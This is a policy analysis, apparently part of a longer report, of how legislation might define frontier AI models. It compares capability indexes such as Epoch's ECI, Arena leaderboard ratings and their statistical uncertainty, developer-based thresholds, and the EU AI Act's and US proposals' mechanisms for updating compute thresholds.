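Principal component analysis requires a score for every model on every benchmark, but most of those scores are missing in practice. Few people still test new models on benchmarks from 2023, and models from 2023 would score close to zero on many current ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, just under a fifth of the possible combinations. It also presents a method for combining such scores, which Epoch AI uses to produce the Epoch Capabilities Index.

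The method comes from educational testing, where it is called item response theory. Suppose one student gets 90% in an easy exam and another gets 60% in a hard one. Their marks are not comparable until some other students take both exams. If those students average 90% in the easy exam and 40% in the hard one, the second student is probably the stronger of the two. The index makes such comparisons for all models and benchmarks at once. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

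expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the model is expected to score 50%. The slope α determines how fast the expected score rises as capability increases. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the reported scores, without using release dates or training compute.

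Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4:

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates models of similar ability better than WeirdML does, but only over a narrow range. A model needs to gain about 13 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML. The index combines benchmarks with different difficulties and slopes, so it can cover a much longer range than any one of them.

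Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, with no maximum. These anchors give a legislature the stable unit that the principal-component score lacks, as long as Epoch AI keeps them, and it says it may revisit them.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Epoch runs some of the tests itself and takes other results from public leaderboards and developers' reports. Developers can choose which results to report, so Epoch relies on its own tests and the leaderboards to limit the bias. It corrects for lucky guesses and for known mistakes in the benchmarks. In the first version of one mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, 43% of the problems contained errors. Epoch also takes each model's best result across settings and leaves out models with fewer than four scores.

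Google DeepMind, which any frontier law would regulate, paid for the original paper, and two of its researchers co-wrote it. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as an independent product, and the code is public.

### Error bars and current leaders

*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains how Epoch changed its calculation of uncertainty in November 2026. The new method estimates a range of plausible capabilities for each model. Epoch publishes the average of that range with a 90% credible interval, which should contain the true value with 90% probability. The two anchor models have no error bars because their scores are fixed by definition.

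These intervals can be wide compared with the gaps between leading models. Under the older method, Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The new method also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A statute could use such figures to set how sure the regulator must be before treating a model as close to the frontier.

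Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set the record at 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra now top the index. Hong gave these two models and four others real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. The index can still serve as a reference point, because an indexed trigger depends only on which models lead and by how much.

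A gap in points also corresponds roughly to a gap in time. The top score rose by 24 points in the 15 months from GPT-5's release in August 2025 to Fable 5.2, or about 1.6 points a month, so a margin of five points would cover models up to about three months behind the leader. But Epoch AI calculates that the top score rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, so a fixed margin now covers a shorter period than it would have in 2023.

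The top score rises in jumps, so the line would too. With a margin of five points, the line would have been at 164 before 9 November and at 169 afterwards. Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave both Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Both models would have been covered before 9 November and exempt afterwards, though neither had changed.

Scores also change when nobody releases a new model. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164, three and two points below the later figures. Epoch recalculates the whole index as results arrive, so new data about some models can change the scores of others. The November change of method explains only part of these differences, since it moved the stronger models' scores by about one point on average. A law that used the index would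 have to specify a particular edition, much as contracts linked to inflation specify a particular month's figures.

### Why two indexes can name different leaders

Both methods assume that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues say that this is untrue and that they made the assumption for simplicity. They tested it by comparing the index's predictions with actual results. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. The index was also better than most single benchmarks at predicting the length of task that a model can complete by itself.

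The prediction errors differed by developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a software benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that involves interpreting images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind train their models for different strengths. If so, which company leads depends partly on which benchmarks are used.

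In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra led the general index by two points and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A rule covering models within two points of the best software score would have a threshold of 165 or higher, so it would exclude GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model overall.

Rival general indexes also rank models differently. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scored GPT-6 Astra the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points behind Fable 5.1, while Epoch ranked it above both. After the November releases, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. It also scored GPT-6 Astra at about 57, down from 61 in September, so the scale had apparently changed.

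This disagreement matters less for a rule that covers every model near the top than for one that covers only the leader. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, and that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is between four and five months of progress. A rule with a margin of that size would have covered all ten, whichever was really first.

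### General ability or dangerous ability

A more basic objection is that a general index measures the wrong abilities. Lawmakers worry about particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a model's average score across mathematics, programming and general knowledge is only indirect evidence about those dangers. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* acknowledges that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks.

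Joaquin Vanschoren, a co-author of the principal-component proposal, addresses this objection in a separate report for the Joint Research Centre, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025). He argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model well short of the frontier can still help someone carry out a cyberattack. He proposes a two-trigger framework, in which officials would consider both a model's general capability and its results on tests for specific harms. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models names four such harms: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI.

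Vanschoren considers the tests for cybersecurity harms fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. He cites a survey of 144 safety datasets, many of which cover only a narrow topic or contain unreliable questions written by AI models.

A danger-specific reference point looks most practical in cybersecurity. When Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model was much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks to check, and concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits. Epoch now publishes a separate Cyber ECI, which adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general set. An early version of Mythos Preview has a Cyber ECI score but no score on the general index, so the model that sets the cyber reference point could be missing from the general ranking. Cyber tests can also become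 too easy to measure further progress. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one of them, ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Many safety benchmarks instead measure whether a model will help with dangerous requests. One example is AILuminate, a set of tests covering 12 hazards. Vanschoren notes that many models fail more than 10% of these tests. Such results may justify extra duties, but they make a poor reference point. If the threshold for regulation depended on the model with the worst results, a developer could escape regulation because a competitor released a model that did worse.

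Even for abilities, distance from the leader is an odd way to measure danger, because a working attack does as much damage whether or not a more capable model exists. In November 2026 Bogaart and colleagues reported that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. A month earlier, Mantell and Stewart had reported that the best downloadable model was six to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity. At the recent pace of the general index, that gap is around ten points, so a five-point margin would exclude it.

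Developers' own safety policies set fixed levels for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses the model's biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement abilities against levels called High and Critical, which do not depend on what competitors have built. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes both setting and testing such levels as challenging in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Still, fixed levels match the concern about dangerous abilities better than a model's distance from the frontier does. A general index is the more sensible way to locate the frontier, and tests for specific dangers work better as a second trigger with its own fixed levels.

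Vanschoren's plan for applying two triggers partly defeats their purpose. To save money, the plan would start every model with cheap general capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that score low and raise no concerns would generally skip the detailed safety tests, unless they were designed or deployed for a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis. A model with modest general scores that is unusually good at hacking or biology could pass this screen, even though the second trigger is meant to catch such models. Adding short cyber and biology tests to the first round would close most of that gap.

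## The case for a short ranked list

A law can also cover the best few models of the day, or the companies that make them, without specifying a distance from the leader. Erben and colleagues want compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They describe the target as the top N models by training compute in each review period, with N based on a market analysis of the leading developers. They want to keep the number manageable because each assessment may take a lot of expert time and regulators have limited capacity. They use the top N as a target when setting a threshold, but a statute could also cover the top N directly.

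A top-15 rule always covers 15 models, whatever developers build, so the regulator knows how long the list will be. Kumar and Manning's forecasts for a distance rule, by contrast, had wide intervals.

A short ranked list also needs only an order, not a meaningful scale. Artificial Analysis apparently changed its scale in the autumn of 2026, which might have changed what a five-point margin meant, but a top-ten list would have stayed the same as long as the models kept their order.

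Ranks are also less sensitive to mistakes about the leader. Among the five invented models in the first section, halving the estimate of A's compute made the distance rule cover D, but the top three by compute would still be A, B and C. Mistakes matter for a ranked list when they are about models near the last covered place.

### From votes to ratings

Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena, publishes the best-known ranking of AI models. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. On 22 November, Arena (2026) listed 427 models for everyday chat, with 9.2 million votes.

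A simple win rate would be unfair, because a model could win often by meeting weak opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain that Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also common in sport and online gaming. Each model has a rating R, and on the usual scale

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A computer finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, A's rating is about 70 points higher. If B also wins 60 of 100 votes against C, A's rating is 141 points above C's, and A would be expected to win 69% of votes between them, even if nobody has compared the two directly. This works only if the votes are a fair sample, voters who favor A over B and B over C also tend to favor A over C, and a chain of comparisons links every model to every other.

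The top ratings are close together. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's lists, gave the top ten for chat on 30 November:

| Place | Model | Developer | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1527 ± 10 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1520 ± 5 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1512 ± 8 | 5,611 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 1512 ± 6 | 17,102 |
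| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1507 ± 6 | 18,959 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1504 ± 4 | 45,277 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1503 ± 3 | 84,109 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1502 ± 8 | 5,842 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1502 ± 5 | 22,920 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 1501 ± 4 | 64,030 |

The model in 30th place had 1482 points. By the formula, visitors would prefer the first-place model to it only 56% of the time.

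### Why third and sixth place can be a tie

The figure after each ± is a margin of error, which shrinks as votes accumulate. It gives a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true rating about 95% of the time. The interval is 1504 to 1520 for Gemini 4 Neon, in third place, and 1500 to 1508 for Claude Fable 5, in sixth, so any rating from 1504 to 1508 is plausible for both.

Neon leads by 8 points. If the two errors are independent, the margin of error on that lead is √(8² + 4²), or about 9 points, so the true gap could be anything from 17 points in Neon's favour to 1 point in Fable 5's. Neon is probably the better-liked model, but its lead falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

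Arena publishes a "rank spread" for each model, the range of places it might really hold. A model's best possible place is one more than the number of models whose whole interval is above its own. On 30 November, only Carbon's and Argon's intervals were entirely above Fable 5's, so its best possible place was third. No model's interval was entirely above Neon's, so Neon could have been first. In a table from mid-November, Arena gave the third-placed model a spread of 1 to 8 and the sixth-placed model a spread of 3 to 11.

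This method is cautious, because two models' intervals can overlap even when a direct test of the gap between them shows a difference. Those two mid-November models were rated 1511 ± 6 and 1503 ± 3, so their intervals overlap slightly, but the 8-point gap is larger than its margin of about 6.7. A statute that treats ties specially would have to specify which test to use.

A top-five rule would also have to specify how to treat ties. On the 30 November list, the models in sixth to tenth place all overlapped with the fifth, Claude Opus 5.5. If the rule included everything tied with fifth place, it would cover at least ten models, and the regulator would lose the predictable workload. If it ignored ties, it would regulate Opus 5.5 and exempt Fable 5 because of a three-point gap, which means visitors prefer Opus 5.5 to Fable 5 about 50.4% of the time.

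Composite indexes produce ties too. In an earlier edition of Epoch AI's index, the intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped almost entirely.

### Private testing and the dispute over it

Voting has another weakness if developers can choose which results become public. Singh and colleagues examined this using data from 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the study's 13 authors worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard.

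"The Leaderboard Illusion" traced the anonymous models in about 5,800 Arena battles from early 2025 to their makers. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google had tested 10. Arena published a score only for the version that a developer released. A rating is partly luck, so the best of several ratings is too high on average, even if all the variants are equally good.

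To see how large the effect could be, the team entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The team also simulated the gain from picking the best variant, but the published figures are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points for 20.

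LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and finds that it disappears as new votes arrive. It also notes that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who picks the highest score is exploiting that noise.

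The figure of 11 points is plausible. The best of 50 equally good variants should score about 2.25 standard errors too high, which is about 11 points when the margin is ±10, like Carbon's, and the standard error is therefore about 5. Much larger gains require variants that differ in quality, and then the developer has partly found a version that visitors like better. But even 11 points matters for a rule based on rank, because on 30 November 11 points separated third place from tenth.

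The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena replied that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, that the policy had been public since March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models before release. It promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. Software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first response did not address the main issue, that companies could publish their best score and quietly withdraw the others.

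Arena also shows some models more often than others. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles, while the maximum for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. But frequent appearances give a developer more data about what visitors ask and prefer. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result does not establish a similar gain on the live leaderboard.

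A high place on a leaderboard is good publicity, but if a law used the ranking, a developer just inside the legal cut-off would have a reason to publish its lowest-scoring variant or stay off the leaderboard. The law would therefore need to make entry compulsory and, as Singh and colleagues recommend, ban withdrawing scores.

### Duplicates, departures and lists of fixed length

*The World's Best AI Models Have a New King* (Elmarhar, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models held the top five places on Arena's overall list in July 2026. A rule covering the top five models on that list would have applied to Anthropic and exempted all its competitors.

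Some of the duplicates are barely different models. IT之家 reported that in early August, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that reasons at length before answering ranked second and the ordinary version ranked fourth. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists other entries by effort setting, such as "medium", "high" or "max", which controls how much work a model puts into an answer. In late November, Gemini 4 Neon's label on the chat list changed from "high" to "extra high", and IT之家 counted it as a new entry. It was probably the same entry, since its vote count rose only from 5,555 to 5,611. A statute would have to specify when two settings count as one model. Otherwise a developer could push its own weaker models, or a competitor's, off the list by entering more versions of its best model.

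Models can also leave the list without getting worse. On 7 September, IT之家 listed Claude Opus 4.6 in second place with 1505 points. By 30 November, five other models had passed it and it was seventh with 1503 points, a score change well within the margin of error. A top-five rule would have stopped covering it. An indexed trigger is supposed to drop models when the frontier moves on, but a rank rule drops them even when the frontier has moved very little.

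New entries are also unstable, in their case because their first ratings come from few votes. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max entered in fifth place with 1496 points in early August and was 22nd with 1480 five weeks later. Lower down, IT之家 reported Claude Opus 4.8 in 27th place on 16 November with 1482 points. A week later it was off the list, which seems to stop at 30th place, and IT之家 had GLM 5.3 last, also with 1482 points. The week after that, Opus 4.8 was back on the list in 30th place and GLM 5.3 was gone.

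This turnover weakens the argument about workload. Three of the ten leading chat models on 30 November had first appeared on the lists of 16 and 23 November. If the regulator has to assess every model that joins the list, its workload depends on how often new models join, which a fixed list length does not limit.

A fixed length also ignores how far apart the models are. On the chat list, the models ranked third to tenth were within 11 points of one another, so any cut-off among them would have been close to arbitrary. On Arena's list for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a net improvement score of 27.4%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 19.1% and Gemini 4 Neon with 18.3%. A top-five rule would have covered four models that were clearly behind. A law could cover only those top-five models within a set margin of the leader,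 but then it would need a meaningful scale after all.

### Covering developers instead of models

Duplicates don't matter if the law covers developers, because Anthropic's six entries in the top ten then count as one company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They estimate that five to ten American firms are building frontier systems, and expect this group to change far more slowly than the leading models do. Their sample statute covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

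They argue that some risks do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. The danger might also come from using two of the company's models together, such as a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows about them.

Covering developers also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Companies constantly adjust and combine models, so a law that requires a report on each new one has to specify how large a change must be to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers instead report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any of their models, and disclose big decisions between reports.

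A company might try to escape the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, any such attempt would be obvious. Another objection is that models well behind the frontier may become dangerous as abilities spread. They think a law for leading developers would still be necessary then, but admit they have no very good answer for other developers.

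Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending threshold is still fixed, but in dollars instead of operations. As budgets grow, more companies will cross it. An indexed version could cover the five largest spenders, or every company that spends at least a tenth as much as the largest. Either would require spending figures that private companies seldom publish. A spending test could also miss an efficient newcomer, since Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

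They also mention a hybrid, in which a company is covered if it has trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP. A ranked list could work the same way, ranking developers by their best model and covering the top few. Even proposals that target developers rather than models need some test of this kind. For instance, a plan in the legal publication Lawfare would create an industry self-regulator whose rules bind all frontier developers, so someone has to determine which developers those are.

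### Who led in late 2026

The answer depends on the ranking. The table gives Arena's lists of 30 November and Artificial Analysis's index after that month's releases.

| Ranking | Top two | Place of Claude Fable 5.2 | Place of GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, everyday chat | Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon | 8th | outside the top ten |
| Arena, web development | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 1st | 7th |
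| Arena, agents | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 1st | 6th or 7th |
| Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | 1st | 2nd |

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also top Epoch's index. A top-five rule based on the chat list would have exempted both. The chat list is based on Arena's votes, which, as IT之家 notes, reflect what visitors like rather than what a model can do. Everyday requests are also probably too easy to reveal much about the abilities that concern lawmakers.

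The rankings for chat and web development overlap more on developers than on models. The top three models for chat were all Google's and the top three for web development were all Anthropic's, so the two lists had no model in common. With each developer counted once, the top three for chat were Google, Meta and Anthropic, and the top three for web development were Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A law that covered every developer in the top three of either list would have applied to four companies.

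## The case for periodic official judgement

Which company leads can depend on whether the measure is training compute, test scores or rankings, and any of these measures can become unreliable when developers change how they build models. One response is to have an authority decide at intervals where the frontier lies, using the most reliable evidence at the time, instead of writing a formula into the statute.

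The history of American export controls on supercomputers supports this view. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts that in the 1990s the rules defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid harming the American computer industry. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. A formula that raised the limit automatically would have kept up with faster machines, but it would not have replaced the obsolete measure. However, officials were already in charge of these rules and still fell years behind.

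### The EU's moving definition and fixed presumption

The EU's AI Act is the main example in force. Article 3(64) sets no number or date for its requirement that a model "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so the standard rises whenever the best models improve. This is in effect an indexed trigger with a distance rule of about zero.

How many models the definition covers depends on which ones count as the most advanced. Among the five invented models in the first section, B had the top score, 91. If B alone is the most advanced, no other model matches it. If A, B, C and D are all among the most advanced, a new model needs to score only 86, as A did, to match one of them. The definition allows both readings, so an official has to choose between them.

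Two further articles set out the procedure. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026, describes two ways a model can be classified as having systemic risk. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which officials evaluate with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks. The second is for the Commission to decide that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The presumption at 10^25 FLOP applies to the first.

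So the definition moves with the frontier, while the presumption stays where it is and gradually catches models that are nowhere near the best.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. With that notification, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to prove this, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the category.

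This right concerns systemic risk, not distance from the leading models. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so a provider could reasonably argue that a model far behind the frontier cannot present one. That argument fits awkwardly with the word "exceptionally", because if most models above 10^25 FLOP were far behind, being behind would not be exceptional. Raising the threshold would then make more sense than granting dozens of individual exemptions.

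The notification may also fall due before there is a finished model to test, because a developer has a fairly good idea of its total compute before training starts. The provider would then have to argue from plans and forecasts.

### Designation below the line

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

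Annex XIII lists seven criteria for such decisions:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
- its reach among business users
- its number of registered end users

The recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's edition of the Act, calls for an overall assessment of these criteria. The criteria have no weights, so two careful officials could reach different conclusions from the same facts. The last two are also unrelated to the frontier. A cheap, popular model could qualify because of its reach, and one of the six studies that the European Commission (2025) collected to help it apply the Act is about reach. Designation is therefore a way to identify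 models that matter, and only partly a way to identify the most advanced ones.

Leaving the category is slower than entering it. The provider of a designated model must wait at least six months before asking for reassessment, and must give reasons that have arisen since the decision. By then, a model that led on the day of its designation could be well behind. A provider whose model entered through the compute presumption has no equivalent right under Article 52 to ask again later, so for that model, too, much depends on the Commission keeping the compute threshold up to date.

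### What the Commission has done with its powers

Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds when this is necessary for them to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators. It decides when a change to the thresholds is necessary, and there is no timetable for making that judgement.

The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the official text of July 2026, which included that year's amendments to the Act. Rijo gave the same figure in October, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it since.

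The Commission has faced this question for some time. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that it would brief member states on its plans in September 2025. An internal note from early 2026 listed the threshold review among the year's priorities and the systemic-risk criteria among the items to set aside, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) noted that the Commission had still not committed to an update. Experts and EU governments had urged one, and tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months.

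The Commission does review the technology. It presented a stocktaking of recent developments to the member states' representatives on 18 November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A version shown two days earlier to an advisory forum covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Uuk's account of the two meetings mentions no new threshold.

Leaving the threshold unchanged may have been the right decision, even if nobody planned it. If the Commission had raised it to 10^26 FLOP, as Erben and colleagues recommended, the presumption would not have covered most of the 2026 Claude models, and officials would have had to find and designate the frontier ones individually. But Article 51 does not require the Commission to explain why it keeps a threshold, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it chose to keep this one or put off deciding.

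Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. This list would be very useful for an indexed trigger because it would be an official statement of which models count. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a press release from late July, doesn't mention such a list, and none seems to have followed.

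The Commission's AI Office must still have some working view of which models belong on it. On 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That view probably relies heavily on what providers have told the Office. Three civil society groups, supported by researchers such as Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter summarised by Uuk that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations.

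It is harder to establish whether any provider has rebutted the presumption. Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish a provider's arguments or its own response, so outsiders might not know whether a rebuttal had been attempted or had succeeded. A complete public list would at least reveal successful rebuttals, because a model known to exceed 10^25 FLOP would be missing from it.

The route through the scientific panel is very new. The panel's 60 independent experts had only recently held their first meeting when the Commission announced the start of enforcement, and they first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The EU has therefore had little chance to show how well official judgement works for models below the compute threshold. It has so far relied on that fixed threshold for models above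 it.

### How the American clauses compare

The threshold of 10^26 operations began as a rough official judgement about the frontier. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to define which models had to report and to update the definition regularly, and it used 10^26 as a placeholder until the department did so. According to *Legal Considerations*, the most capable models at the time had used 5×10^25 FLOP or less, so the placeholder was at least twice the record. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three state laws now use the number. If the outside guess of 10^27 for today's largest run is right, the threshold is now a tenth of the record.

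The final version of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027 onward. The agency could not have changed the separate condition that training cost more than $100 million. If it had adopted no regulation, the original threshold of 10^26 would have continued to apply.

SB 53, the law California did adopt, gives officials less power. The Department of Technology must report on the definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report goes to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to change the definitions. But the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* quotes the department's instructions, under which the definition of a frontier developer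 should cover developers "who are themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". That is close to an indexed trigger, except that people would update the threshold instead of a formula.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would let a Commerce Department official raise its compute threshold but not lower it. That works if developers keep scaling up and the main danger is regulating too many models, but it does not help with a company that reaches the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP. The bill also allows up to two years between reviews, which is a long time. At the growth rate that Kumar and Manning cite, the largest training run would grow 16- to 25-fold in two years, more than the entire gap in a rule that sets the threshold one order of magnitude below the frontier.

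Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a shorter interval: an agency would review the criteria for covered developers at least annually, with input from industry, academia, government and civil society. Under those criteria, a developer would be covered if it passed the 10^25 FLOP threshold and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. It also wants procedural, judicial and structural safeguards against excessive discretion.

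| Law or proposal | Who can change the line | When | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | when necessary | the number, benchmarks and indicators, designation criteria |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | a state agency | from 2027 | the compute numbers |
| California SB 53 | the legislature, on official advice | after annual reports | any definition |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | a federal official | reviews at least every two years | the number, upwards only |
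| Anthropic's framework | not settled; an agency reviews | reviews at least annually | the criteria for covered developers |

Under the EU Act, the federal bill and the two state measures, the old threshold stays in force if nobody acts. A legislature could reverse that default by writing a formula that moves the threshold automatically and letting officials override the formula when it goes wrong. The threshold would then keep moving even if the authority were too busy or divided to act.

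Maldonado would go further than the review clauses. He proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, maintain a dynamic definition of the frontier. The office would update the definition itself to reflect changes in methods as well as increases in scale. The definition would be binding only if a statute or regulation adopted it.

Officials could also judge a model by whether they already understand models like it, rather than by how far it is from the leader. *Legal Considerations* finds a precedent in the Toxic Substances Control Act, which treats a chemical as new if it is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's inventory. Similarly, an authority could keep a list of AI models whose abilities and risks it understands well, and treat any substantially more capable model as part of the frontier. Models would leave that category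 as officials learned more about them, even if no competitor released anything better. This approach suits the concern about unknown abilities better than measuring distance from the leader does, but someone still has to decide how much testing is enough to understand a model.

### Can a developer know in advance?

A legal duty is hard to follow if a company cannot tell whether it applies. *Legal Considerations* notes that if the definition is unclear, some companies will comply unnecessarily and others will break the law by accident.

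A developer can usually tell before training whether the EU's compute presumption will apply, but not whether its model will meet the definition in Article 3(64). To predict that, it would need to know its model's future scores and which competing models the Commission regards as the most advanced. Designation gives the provider certainty, but the model may already be on sale by then. The Commission's 2025 guidelines help only in part because they offer indicative criteria but no exhaustive method for determining systemic risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* (2025).

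California's legislature anticipated this problem. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law), when the Department of Technology recommends new definitions, it must consider whether a person can find out before training or deployment that the law applies. It must also aim for simple determinations and for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify.

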